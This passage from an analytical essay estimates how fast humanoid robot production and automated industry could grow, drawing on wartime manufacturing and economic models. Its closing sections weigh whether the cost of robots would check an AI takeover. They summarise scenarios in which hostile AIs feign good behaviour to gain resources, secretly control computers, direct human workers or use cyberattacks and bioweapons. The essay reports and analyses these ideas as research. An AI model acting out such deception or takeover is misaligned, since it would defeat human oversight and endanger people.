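Todd mentions that some other input, such as a particular sensor, might run short. A billion robots a year with 2 kWh packs would need 2 billion kWh of batteries, about what battery makers produce now, so output would have to double. A suggestion Todd passed on in the discussion, that this many robots would need ten times the world's lithium output, therefore looks too pessimistic. Magnets are a bigger problem, because at 3 kg per robot they would take about ten times current world production. Reducers are the worst, since a billion robots a year is 2,000 times what today's output could supply.

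The five-year schedule requires tenfold growth each year from Todd's base of 10,000. When a reader compared this with wartime aircraft production, Todd agreed that tenfold growth for five years running sounded like a lot and that the wartime factories hadn't quite managed it.

His slower case assumes that car factories can't or don't convert. In many years, Tesla made twice as many cars as the year before, and at that rate going from 10,000 robots to a billion would take 17 years. He gives 30% a year as a lower bound, because many large companies have sustained that rate for long periods. At 30%, the same growth would take 44 years.

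### What carmakers did in the war

Todd cites as a precedent how quickly car companies switched to making planes and tanks. The companies made an enormous contribution, but the official history describes a slower and more expensive process than converting existing plants.

When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US government had used only a fraction of the car industry's potential for making aircraft. Carmakers were reluctant to convert, and aircraft companies didn't want new competitors. None of the combat-plane plants authorised since June 1940 had delivered an aircraft. For the first year of the war, the country relied largely on extensions to existing aircraft plants, many of which dated from British and French orders. Those orders helped raise the industry's floor space from 9.5 million square feet at the start of 1939 to 25.5 million two years later, and may have brought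 peak production forward by as much as a year.

Much of the carmakers' own aircraft work also took place in new buildings. Chrysler's Dodge division built an engine plant in Chicago that cost $173 million and had as much floor space as the entire American aircraft-engine industry at the start of 1941. Ford built a giant bomber plant at Willow Run in Michigan. It set up a full assembly line from the start, but began production later than most aircraft companies and needed more of their help than it had expected. By 1944 Ford had become the leading example of aircraft mass production. Some newcomers never reached that scale. Higgins Aircraft's plant in New Orleans cost over $23 million and produced two planes before the war ended.

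Private investors would not pay for all of this. Manufacturers feared that a short emergency would leave them with useless factories, and they wanted to write off new plants against tax over five years instead of 16–20. While Congress debated the terms in the summer of 1940, buying almost stopped. Seven weeks after Congress had funded 4,000 planes, the War Department had contracts for 33. Congress granted the five-year write-off that October, but many companies and banks still held back, and the government paid 89% of the $3.84 billion (very roughly $75 billion in today's money) that went into aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945. Across all manufacturing, the government directly financed about two-thirds of the roughly $25 billion invested.

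The plant spending comes to $40,000 for each of the 96,000 military aircraft built in 1944, or a little over a quarter of the average aircraft's price of about $150,000. For humanoids, the middle estimates are $20,000 of plant per robot of yearly capacity and $50,000 to make a robot, so the plant cost is 40% of the production cost. In both cases the factories cost much less than a year's output, but someone has to take the risk of paying for them up front.

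Military aircraft output rose almost sixteenfold from 1940 to 1944, nearly doubling each year. Output by weight grew faster, about 2.6-fold a year, because the aircraft also became larger.

### Six surges in demand

Denain and Rivière start from similar history, comparing yearly output growth before and after a sudden rise in demand in each of six cases. The last two columns below use their figures to show the ratio of the later growth rate to the earlier one, and the yearly output that would result if production started at 200,000 robots a year and grew at the later rate for three years.

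| Case | Growth before | Growth after | Speed-up | From 200,000 a year, after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× a year | 2.8× | 2.2 | 4.4 million |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 | 17.9 million |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 | 1.4 million |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0× | 4.65× | 4.7 | 20.1 million |
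| World FPV drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 | 0.5 million |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0× | 1.7× | 1.7 | 1.0 million |

(FPV drones are small aircraft that a pilot flies by video link. The world figure hides how fast they spread in the war itself, where production grew from workshops to over two million a year.)

Denain and Rivière take a speed-up of 1.4–2.2 from the most comparable cases. They imagine that demand for humanoids surges at the end of 2027, when they expect output to be about 200,000 a year and doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying 2.5 by 1.4–2.2 gives growth of 3.5- to 5.5-fold a year. After three years at that rate, output would be 9–34 million humanoids a year, which they give as roughly 10–30 million.

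The top of that range is hard to defend. None of the six industries grew 5.5-fold a year. The two that came closest were American tanks and a rubber industry that started from almost nothing and received some $700 million of public money for its plants. A speed-up measured on slow-growing industries probably doesn't carry over to one that is already more than doubling every year. The start of a surge is also hard to date, as the British and French aircraft orders show. Using the growth rates themselves, as in the last column, gives between half a million and 20 million, with the fighter-plane rate giving 4.4 million.

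### The range for 2030

Denain and Rivière's forecast is lower than their historical range because they also consider each obstacle to growth. If demand surges at the end of 2027, companies spend much of 2028 building factories, and parts suppliers start to catch up only after about a year. That leaves about two years of fast growth before the end of 2030.

| Humanoids a year at the end of 2030 | Their judgement | What it takes |
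|---|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | Clearly achievable | Little more than the growth reducer makers already plan |
| 5–10 million | Plausible | Aggressive reducer expansion and several waves of factories on schedule |
| Above 15 million | Would need unusual luck | Exceptional growth in reducers, and probably simple hands |

Output could reach the lowest range with almost no surge. If it kept doubling every nine months from 200,000 a year, it would pass 3 million by the end of 2030. Forecasters expect slower growth. IDC (2026), a market research firm, forecast in April that shipments would exceed 510,000 in 2030. By the autumn it had raised this to over 750,000, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026). Omdia expects yearly shipments to pass a million by the early 2030s (Fortune, 2026), and Bank of America forecasts 1.2 million for 2030.

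The 5–10 million range seems a reasonable central estimate for a real surge, because it lies between what manufacturers achieved with fighter planes and with tanks. The bomber plants are a reason for some caution, since they were still at a fifth of capacity 21 months after the contracts, but Chinese companies now build factories much faster than that.

If robots last three years, making ten million a year would support a working fleet of 30 million. That is well above the middle estimate of 8 million for American industry, and far below the 453 million for the world.

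### Where the hundredfold gap comes from

Most of the gap between ten million and a billion comes from differences in how much time each estimate allows and what it counts. Todd allows five years, while Denain and Rivière allow three. If output kept doubling every year, as it did for American military aircraft, two more years would raise ten million to 40 million. At the rate for fighter planes, it would reach 78 million. The extra time therefore accounts for a factor of about four to eight.

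Todd's use of weight accounts for most of the rest of the gap. Estimating by weight gives about 20 times as many robots as estimating by floor space, and multiplying 20 by four to eight gives 80–160. The match is partly luck, because Denain and Rivière's limit comes from reducers and construction time, not floor space. But it shows that the gap can be explained without any unusual disagreement about robots.

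Both estimates assume that buyers would take every robot the factories could make, so demand matters less than it might seem. The estimates differ in how much effort they assume the world would put into making robots. Todd imagines demand large enough to bring in the whole car industry, while Denain and Rivière take their growth rates from wars and admit that demand for robot workers could be far larger than in any of their cases. More money would help with reducers. At the prices Leaderdrive has paid for capacity, reducer plants for a billion robots a year would cost $3–6 trillion, less than a year's sales of the robots. But the shortage of grinding machines would still delay those plants.

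If output is ten million robots a year at the end of 2030, reaching a billion a year would take another four and a half years at the fighter planes' growth rate, or seven years at one doubling a year. Reaching a billion a year therefore looks likely to take seven and a half to ten years from the surge, if the supply of magnets and reducers and the demand for robots keep pace. Meeting the middle estimate for world industry would take only about 150 million robots a year, which the same growth rates would reach five and a half to seven years after the surge.

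### Output in 2026

Denain and Rivière's figure of 16,000 for 2025 matches the number of installations in Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026), so Counterpoint's later figures are the best comparison. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports more than 16,000 in the third quarter, for a total above 38,000.

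Denain and Rivière found a trend of doubling every six months, which implies about 64,000 humanoids in 2026. The first half was almost exactly on that trend. Reaching 64,000 would require 26,000 in the last quarter, about 60% more than in the third. If the last quarter only matches the third, the total will be around 54,000. Growth is therefore probably a little behind the six-month trend, though still very fast, and has slowed to about one doubling every eight months since the first half.

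Robot output is comfortably on course for the slower path in Denain and Rivière's forecast. It ran at 64,000 a year in the third quarter, and from there it needs to double only every ten months to reach 200,000 a year by the end of 2027.

Other counts vary widely. For the first half of 2026, IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids, up 432%, which would put growth ahead of the trend. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives 19,100 from the research firm Smart Analytics Global and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. Small robots probably explain much of the difference. Counterpoint gives UBTECH 4.4% of the market, or a little under 1,000 robots, close to the 921 full-size robots UBTECH reported. Counterpoint must have left out most of the company's 15,000 smaller humanoids. Including them would have raised its world total to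 about 37,000.

Few of the new robots are going into factories. According to Counterpoint, over 60% of shipments in the first half went to entertainment, research and data collection. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%, or about 4,000 robots between them. Shops, theme parks and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. In January, Counterpoint forecast that logistics, manufacturing and carmaking would take 72% of installations in 2027. UBTECH, which sells mainly to factories, has raised its 2026 target for its full-size Walker S robots from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. To meet that target, it would have to deliver more than 4,000 of them in the second half of the year.

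## What changes when robots build robots and factories

The growth estimates so far assume that people build the robots and the factories. If robots could do factory and construction work, they could help make more robots, and output could keep growing without anyone hiring more people. A builder would then pay mainly for a starting fleet, which would build most of the remaining robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar, and separately Binder, estimate that such a system could double in about a year.

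### A starting fleet that multiplies

In the middle estimate for American manufacturing, mining and freight, filling 12 million physical jobs takes eight million robots and $577 billion, or about $72,000 per robot. Suppose the builder instead buys 250,000 robots for $18 billion and puts them all to work making robots and robot factories. If the fleet doubles every year, it reaches 500,000 after one year, a million after two and eight million after five. The formula is:

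years needed = doubling time × log₂(final fleet ÷ starting fleet)

| Starting fleet | Cost of the start | Years to eight million, doubling yearly | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | $577bn | 0 | 0 |
| 1 million | $72bn | 3 | 6 |
| 250,000 | $18bn | 5 | 10 |
| 62,500 | $4.5bn | 7 | 14 |

Starting smaller means the builder has to wait longer and give up whatever else the robots could have done in the meantime. Wear matters less in a growing fleet than in one of fixed size. If robots last three years and output doubles yearly, the robots wearing out now were built when output was an eighth as large, so replacing them takes an eighth of current production.

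If labour were the only limit, growth could be much faster than this. At five jobs per $1 million of output, making a $50,000 robot takes a quarter of a person-year of work across the whole supply chain, and about 70% of that work is physical. A robot that does the work of 1.5 people could therefore supply the physical labour for more than eight new robots a year.

At the manufacturing average of $2.10 of capital per dollar of value added, the plants needed to build 250,000 robots a year would cost about $26 billion, more than the starting robot fleet. A builder might use existing plants at first, but once those are full, plant capacity has to double each time the fleet does.

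A very small start is also limited because some plants can't be built small. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* estimates that a cutting-edge chip plant costs $10–25 billion and takes two to four years to build. A builder with $4.5 billion couldn't afford one and would have to keep buying chips from other companies.

### Davidson and Hadshar's yearly doubling

Davidson and Hadshar assume today's physical technology, plus cheap and plentiful AI that can control robots as well as people control their bodies. They used two methods. First, they estimated how soon a humanoid would earn back its own cost, which gave the result mentioned earlier of one to two years, shortened by AI. They put more weight on the second method, estimating how long today's factories take to produce value equal to that of their own plant and equipment.

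The average of $2.10 of capital per dollar of yearly value added implies a doubling time of about two years. This estimate leaves out human labour, which is roughly half the cost of making things, but Davidson and Hadshar expect running factories day and night to outweigh that. They also expect superhuman AI management to shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to about a year or less. They call the work a rough research note, and one line in its appendix gives the doubling time as "a few years" instead.

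The two-year starting point is slightly too long because it leaves out what new machines produce before the two years are up. With continuous reinvestment, the same figures give about 17 months, or 20 months if 7% of the capital wears out each year.

The gain from AI management is harder to defend. Davidson and Hadshar cite evidence that the best workers produce 1.5–2 times as much as the average worker, and the best firms about three times as much as the average firm. A later part of *The AI industrial explosion* compares plants within single industries, where a plant in the top tenth gets roughly 50% more output than the average plant from the same inputs. Only about a third of that gap seems to come from things AI could fix, such as management. On those figures, better management adds perhaps a sixth to output, which is far short of doubling it.

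Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to speed up as robot makers gain experience. They estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled.

### A model of 398 industries

Binder's estimate covers the mines, power stations and builders that a calculation for manufacturing alone leaves out. *The AI industrial explosion* estimates how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work and all output went into making more machines, buildings and materials. It assumes that production methods stay as they were in 2017.

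With one industry, the answer is a simple fraction:

growth rate = (1 − inputs used up − wear) ÷ capital needed

For each dollar of yearly output, a hypothetical industry uses up 50 cents of materials, loses 6 cents to wear and needs 80 cents of plant. If it reinvests the remaining 44 cents in plant, it grows at a continuous rate of 0.44 ÷ 0.80, or 0.55 a year, and doubles in 0.693 ÷ 0.55 years, about 15 months.

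The full model has 398 industries, and they have to stay in balance with each other:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

x lists each industry's output, and A is the grid of purchases used earlier to count jobs in a supply chain. D gives the goods needed to replace worn-out capital, K gives the buildings and equipment each industry needs, and g is the growth rate. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the highest possible g and the one mix of industries that can sustain it.

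Robots and computing then take the place of wages. A $30,000 robot body replaces four workers who would each earn $70,000 a year, so replacing each dollar of yearly wages for physical work takes about 10 cents' worth of robot. Replacing any worker, at a desk or on a factory floor, also takes computing. An eight-chip server does about 30 quadrillion calculations a second. In the model, one quadrillion is enough to match a human brain, which is the basis for its figure of 130 workers per $425,000 server. That comes to about 5 cents of computing hardware per dollar of yearly wages.

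The table gives the growth rate for three prices of machine labour. Emergency operation means running day and night, as in a war, with realistic stops for maintenance.

| How hard existing plant runs | Free labour | Robots and computing paid for | Both cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| At full capacity in existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Emergency operation | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
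| Every hour of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

At a growth rate of 0.79 a year, the economy doubles in about ten and a half months. At today's working hours it doubles in about 15 months, close to the 17–20 months that Davidson and Hadshar's figures give before any help from AI management. Longer working hours therefore account for much of the difference between doubling within a year and doubling more slowly.

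The result also holds outside the United States. With free labour and coarser tables, the same method gives rates from 0.39 a year for Germany to 0.68 for France, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data are faulty. The sample doesn't include China, which would matter more for robots than any of these countries.

### Why the robots are the small part

Paying for the robots and computing lowers growth in emergency operation only from 0.85 to 0.79. If growth is surplus divided by capital, as in the one-industry formula, that drop corresponds to about 8% more capital. Making both ten times as expensive lowers growth to 0.46, which corresponds to about 85% more capital. Even then, more than half the capital would be in the plant, machines and buildings that the robots work with, and the economy would still double in 18 months.

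American manufacturers hold about $420,000 of plant and equipment per employee. At Binder's prices, the robot and computing that replace one worker cost about $10,800.

Output follows the same pattern. In the fastest-growing mix, construction makes up 19.5% of output, compared with 4.7% today, and machinery makes up 17.1%, compared with 1.1%. Robot manufacturing accounts for 1.4% and data centres for 0.5%.

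However, Binder assumes that robots are cheap and very capable. The middle estimate in the earlier calculation of the total cost was $48,100 per job, about four and a half times Binder's figure. Interpolating between the last two columns of the table suggests growth of around 0.6 a year at that price, or a doubling time of nearly 14 months. The high estimate was $472,600 per job, which is more than the value of plant per manufacturing worker and far outside the range tested in the model. Robots that work at a quarter of human speed would be a substantial part of the cost.

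### Building delays, mines, energy and consumption

*The AI industrial explosion* adds the main brakes one after another. These are the results for emergency operation:

| Added to the model | Growth rate a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 10½ months |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice as much capital | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Building and delivery delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
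| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

Construction delays sacrifice more growth when the economy is growing fast. Steel in a half-finished factory produces nothing, and if the economy doubles every ten months, a two-year wait forgoes more than two doublings. On average, materials wait only about half the construction time, because builders add them gradually. The 0.59 figure is based on an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment.

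The series repeats the mistaken claim that Tesla's Shanghai plant took 168 days to build. The error hardly affects the result, because an average wait of six months corresponds to about a year of construction, slightly longer than the plant actually took.

As ores get poorer, realistic increases in the cost of mining metals would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. Copper is the worst case among the common metals. The average copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5%, and halving the grade means processing twice as much rock for the same amount of metal. But a growing machine economy mostly needs iron, which is abundant, and aluminium can replace copper in many uses.

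Oil is a much bigger problem. Doubling the economy's capital would take an estimated 700–1,000 billion of the about 1,500 billion barrels that remain recoverable. If oil and gas extraction needed five times as much capital, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.58. Coal would last far longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

Replacing fossil fuels also slows growth, because solar and nuclear power need more capital up front. With costs projected for 2030, a nuclear-powered economy would grow at 0.50 a year, and one powered by solar with four hours of battery storage would grow at 0.45. Four hours of storage doesn't last the night, so an economy relying only on solar would need more storage and grow more slowly. At today's costs, Binder estimates that the doubling time of an economy without fossil fuels would be closer to two years than one.

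Consumption slows growth more than any other factor in the table, and it is the hardest to predict because it depends on choices. People now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces. If they consumed half of an automated economy's output, both the economy and the supply of goods reaching them would double every 20 months. Binder expects competition to keep reinvestment high. If two countries start with equal output and could each grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvests only half its output, the other will produce about twice as much after two years. A democracy might still vote for more consumption, at least for a while.

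### Changing an existing economy takes several years

The figures so far are for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The United States has too many shops and offices and too few steelworks and machine makers. The second part of *The AI industrial explosion* models the shift from today's mix to the right one. In the model, a planner decides what each industry makes and builds, without letting anyone's consumption fall.

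Machinery and metal production double within months, because they start small and the planner can give them a lot of resources. Electricity and other utilities take longest, since they are already large and need a great deal of capital. In emergency operation with no building delays, they take 2.4 years to double, then 1.4 years to double again and 1.1 years for a third time. Delays and consumption lengthen the first doubling:

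| Share of output saved | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

If half the output is saved and the delay is half a year, the second doubling takes another 2.3 years. Scrapping unneeded buildings for their materials would save at most a few months, because most existing capital is either in use or, like housing, not much help in building factories.

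In the version with no building delays, the robot population passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder considers the early part broadly comparable with Denain and Rivière's work, which he summarises as 5–15 million humanoids a year in 2030 if demand surges. But the model's timeline leaves out some of the time needed to open the first robot factories, and it assumes that robots can do every job from the first day.

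A simpler calculation in the same part finds that cutting investment by a factor of 130 delays a doubling of total output by only about seven years. It treats the automated sector as a separate economy in which investors put a fixed share of national output each year. If they invest 13%, roughly what Americans now spend on physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest 0.1%, or about $30 billion a year, it doubles in about twelve. The calculation assumes that the sector can contain every necessary industry on a small scale.

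### Objections to the model

#### Fixed methods

A real automated economy would not keep using 2017 production methods. Today's plants save labour by using expensive machines, and they include offices, canteens and payroll departments that robots don't need. The third part of *The AI industrial explosion* finds that changing these methods should speed up growth. With more detailed building delays, growth starts at 0.68 a year, and removing what only human workers need raises it to 0.88.

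Some older methods would also help. A 1947 steel mill used many more workers than a modern one but less capital per ton, which is worthwhile when labour is cheap. American input-output tables show that the maximum growth rate with free labour has fallen by more than half since 1947. Combining old methods with shorter-lived equipment and better management gives a central range for the growth rate of 1–2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. The savings on offices look reliable, but the rest is much less certain because it assumes that builders could bring back old methods, or make machines flimsier, without losing too much quality.

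#### Scarce machines inside broad industries

The model can also fail to show that a particular machine is scarce, because it measures the machinery an industry needs in dollars. A dollar spent on grinding machines for reducers counts the same as a dollar spent on similar machines that anyone can make. The transition model is even less detailed, with only 71 industries.

Chipmaking is the most worrying example. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* points out that the most advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of them, at about $300 million each. These machines are a tiny share of the economy's capital, but more steel and concrete can't substitute for them.

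Binder, writing as djbinder in an online discussion, replied that chips are a small share of the capital even on pessimistic assumptions, and that a larger industry can make up for long delivery times. He conceded that he hadn't investigated this in detail and that the bottleneck might be hidden within a larger sector. His reply applies better to an economy whose industries have already grown to the right proportions than to the first few years. In the American bomber programme, late machine tools held up whole plants even though they were a small part of the cost.

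*The AI industrial explosion* bases its delivery times on how long a turbine or transformer takes to make, and leaves out the years a buyer may spend in the queue. This is reasonable in the long run, because manufacturers can expand until the queue disappears, but a builder starting now would still have to wait or pay to go first.

#### Full automation as a premise

In every version of the model, machines can do all the work. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Vasco Grilo (2026) thinks the series shows that such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is, which is a fair comment.

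Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model growth while automation is incomplete. They treat tasks as "weak links", meaning that the scarcest task limits output even if everything else is unlimited. If AI continues the past pattern of automation in American business, growth in their model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, but only once machines take over the last human tasks.

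Binder has two replies. First, he measures physical output, so people can keep doing jobs such as babysitting without slowing its growth. Second, if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers released from the other nineteen could move to it, which would let production grow twentyfold, or more than four doublings, before labour ran short. The arithmetic is right, but the released workers would have to be able to do the remaining task. If that task is repairing lithography machines, retraining a warehouse worker would take years.

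He expects slow adoption and regulation to delay this growth but not prevent it, since any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than those that didn't. The growth depends on robots being able to do the work, and economic data show little sign of that yet. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* tracks how much of the money spent on a product goes to machines and other capital, and how much goes to labour, across the whole supply chain. A capital share of 100% would mean that machines could reproduce themselves without human work. In July 2026, the share for electronics was flat or falling slightly.

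## Whether the cost would stop an AI that wanted to do without human workers

An AI system that got rid of the people who run power stations and repair chip plants would soon stop working. It would need millions of machines to take their place, and some people find the price of those machines reassuring. Their argument has four premises:

1. An AI system can't do without people until machines do their physical work.
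2. Those machines, and the factories that make them, cost a very large sum.
3. An AI acting against human wishes couldn't raise or spend that sum without people noticing.
4. The cost therefore gives people time and warning.

Cotra accepts the first premise, since AIs that killed everyone before they could maintain themselves would destroy themselves too. Lee, her opponent in the 2026 debate, comes closest to holding all four. He told her that physical projects take much longer than software partly because they are capital-intensive, and he made the rest of the case in a reply to readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI. He imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the online labour of a million workers trying to build an army of robots. He argued that almost everywhere in the developed world it would need a permit for a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive.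 The workers would realise what they were making, and some would tell the government. On a remote island, the AI would first have to build ports and airports, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small workshops around the world could make small arms, but not the heavy equipment needed to win a war. Lee concluded that governments would stop such a project long before it became a global threat.

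Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a broader version of the argument, in which factory building times and regulation help spread the change over decades. Even Carl Shulman, a researcher who takes the risk of an AI takeover very seriously, accepts part of the argument. In podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), he said that nobody could build a nation-scale military by stealing tens of billions of dollars.

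### Taking over without replacing everyone

The first premise is about doing without people, which is harder than taking control of them. Cotra thinks AI systems could take over the world and keep control of it while people still did key physical jobs.

Davidson and Hadshar expect a stage in which AI directs human workers through phones or other sensors. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, partly because office workers would move into manual jobs. The estimate is probably too high, because it includes a generous allowance for better management. But a workforce like this would need almost no robots, so the price of robots wouldn't protect anyone from an AI that was willing to keep human workers.

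Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a society this way a decade or more before robots could replace people. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it, and he thinks the AI would need tens of millions of them. Cotra, debating Lee, was more concerned about the number falling to thousands or hundreds, because an AI might then be able to coerce or recruit enough people.

Cotra thinks very capable AI might develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, and could do so before there are enough robots to replace human workers. Lee thinks developing such machines might take decades. Nobody has built one yet, so the cost is unknown.

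### The bill beside today's investment

The second premise is true for almost any single company, but not for the world economy. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, the biggest spenders on AI data centres, put roughly $400 billion into capital projects in 2025, and early in 2026 they announced plans to spend around $650 billion that year. Carmakers spend much less, an estimated $100–150 billion a year now, excluding suppliers. That estimate is based on the car industry's revenue, which Shulman told Patel in 2023 was over $2 trillion a year, and on the share of sales that large carmakers typically put into plant and equipment, which is about 5%. Worldwide, fixed investment in buildings, machines and infrastructure is about a quarter of economic output, or roughly $29 trillion a year.

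The table compares these sums with the earlier estimates, spreading the cost of the three larger programmes over three years. The smallest programme is the starting fleet of 250,000 robots, plus plants that can make another 250,000 each year.

| Programme | Cost a year | Share of the four AI companies' 2026 plans | Share of world fixed investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting fleet and plants | $44bn, for one year | 7% | 0.2% |
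| American industry, middle estimate | $192bn | 30% | 0.7% |
| American industry, high estimate | $1.9tn | 290% | 7% |
| World industry, middle estimate | $11tn | 1,700% | 38% |

In the middle case, staffing American manufacturing, mining and freight with robots would cost less than a third of what four companies planned to spend in 2026. But it would cost more than all the world's carmakers together invest, which is one reason to doubt that the carmakers could pay for it from their ordinary budgets.

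These programmes put robots into factories and mines that already exist. An AI without access to those factories and mines would have to build its own. American manufacturers alone hold $5.4 trillion of plant and equipment, and copying a fifth of that would cost over $1 trillion, before adding any mines or power stations. So the cost would be a serious obstacle to an AI working in secret, and a much smaller one to an AI whose owners already controlled the factories.

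Even a company with $192 billion a year to spend would have to wait for scarce parts such as reducers.

### How soon a robot pays for itself

An AI wouldn't need a hidden budget if robots were profitable enough for companies to buy them anyway. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Shulman says a $50,000 robot that matches a top factory worker would pay for itself in months. Both examples assume that the robot works as well as a person.

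By the middle estimates used earlier, one of today's robots costs $50,000 to make and $12,500 to install. The worker it replaces costs $50,000 a year, or $25 an hour. Suppose upkeep, including new hands, costs $2.50 for each hour the robot runs. Today's robots also need an attendant for every five machines, which adds $5 an hour per robot. A robot working at half human speed then saves $12.50 an hour in wages and costs $7.50 an hour to run, for a net saving of $5 an hour before the cost of making and installing it.

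| Performance | Hours a year | Saving an hour, after running costs | Saving a year | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of human speed, with attendant | 6,000 | $0 | $0 | Never |
| 50%, with attendant | 6,000 | $5 | $30,000 | 25 months |
| 56%, with attendant | 1,250 | $6.50 | $8,100 | Nearly 8 years |
| Human speed, one shift, no attendant | 2,000 | $22.50 | $45,000 | 17 months |
| Human speed, day and night, no attendant | 7,000 | $22.50 | $157,500 | 5 months |

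The first two rows use the range UBTECH gave for its own robots in January 2026, 30–50% of human speed, and the third uses the output and hours of Figure's robots at BMW. A robot that lasts 20,000 hours has to work at about 43% of human speed to earn back its cost. That is within UBTECH's range, so today's robots may or may not pay for themselves in an ordinary factory. In China, where a factory worker might cost $15,000 a year, even a robot working at half human speed would lose money.

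Given how robots perform today, companies have reason to run trials and automate a few simple jobs, but not to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. An AI that wanted a robot workforce would therefore have to pay for most of it itself, and it would get very little for the money, because these robots can't run a supply chain however much it spent.

A robot that performed at human level would save about $450,000 over its life, seven times its cost. A buyer willing to wait two years for payback could pay $315,000 for an installed robot. The seller's profit of about $250,000 would pay for enough factory capacity to build another 12 robots a year, so robot makers could finance much of their own growth. The profit would shrink as robots became common and pushed down wages, but new robots would remain worth making as long as an hour of human-speed work was worth at least about $5.60. Even at Chinese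 wages, payback would take only 21 months.

If robots become good enough to replace people, companies will pay for them openly. The third premise holds for an AI that has to act alone, but better robots would make acting alone unnecessary.

### Who builds the robots in takeover scenarios

Writers who take the risk of an AI takeover seriously mostly expect people to build the robots and factories. Holden Karnofsky made this case in his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. He thinks people would by default build many powerful AI systems because doing so is profitable, and might let them operate large numbers of robots and weapons. He expects that AI systems hostile to people would mostly behave well in the meantime, since good behaviour would bring them more resources.

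Karnofsky also describes a stage in which the AIs need their own property, where they can run servers and factories without risk of being shut down. Human allies could buy or rent it for them, so on paper it would belong to people. That arrangement partly answers Lee's point about the permit, because officials would meet a real chief executive, but not his point about scale, since a site big enough to equip an army would need thousands of workers and many deliveries.

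Shulman expects that an AI attempting an early takeover would favour methods that rely on knowledge rather than equipment, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and bargains with human factions. If it waited, people would build the robots, chip plants and military hardware themselves, without knowing that hostile AIs already controlled their computers. The takeover might then consist of a largely automated army disobeying an order. He expects governments to authorise the build-up if they distrust each other, because a country that stayed out would be helpless against a rival that went ahead. Binder's figures show why a delay would worry them. If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival.

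Shulman's timetable is less convincing than his account of the motives. He estimates that converted car plants could make a billion robots a year. Like Todd's estimate, this relies on comparing the weights of cars and robots, so it is probably many times too high.

AI 2027, a scenario published by a group of forecasters in 2025, gives the most detailed version. In 2028, the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI plans the factories and the usual regulations don't apply. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs work there for very high pay, following the AI's instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the zones make a million robots a month. The AI doesn't attack until mid-2030, after governments have let the robot economy spread around the world. The AI 2027 website also outlines a version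 in which the AI easily persuades people to deploy it widely because "it's what the humans wanted to do anyways".

Reaching a million robots a month by the end of 2028 looks too fast. If they were humanoids, output would have to grow about ninefold a year from its level in the third quarter of 2026, roughly twice the fastest rate in Denain and Rivière's six historical cases. In the scenario, superintelligent AI designs the robots and manages the work, so past growth isn't a strict limit, but the AI would still have to get enough reducers. The investment is more believable than the date, because trillions of dollars would be a modest share of world investment over a few years.

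Davidson and Hadshar think many routes to an AI takeover depend on AI controlling new physical infrastructure, so faster industrial growth could bring a takeover sooner. Davidson and MacAskill discuss competition between countries in *When will AI transform the physical world?* (2026), a podcast from the research organisation Forethought, including why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in industrial growth even if they had lost the race to develop AI. Such a government could be the one that waives the permits Lee relies on.

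### The case for slow growth

Lee, whose main objection isn't about cost, puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years.

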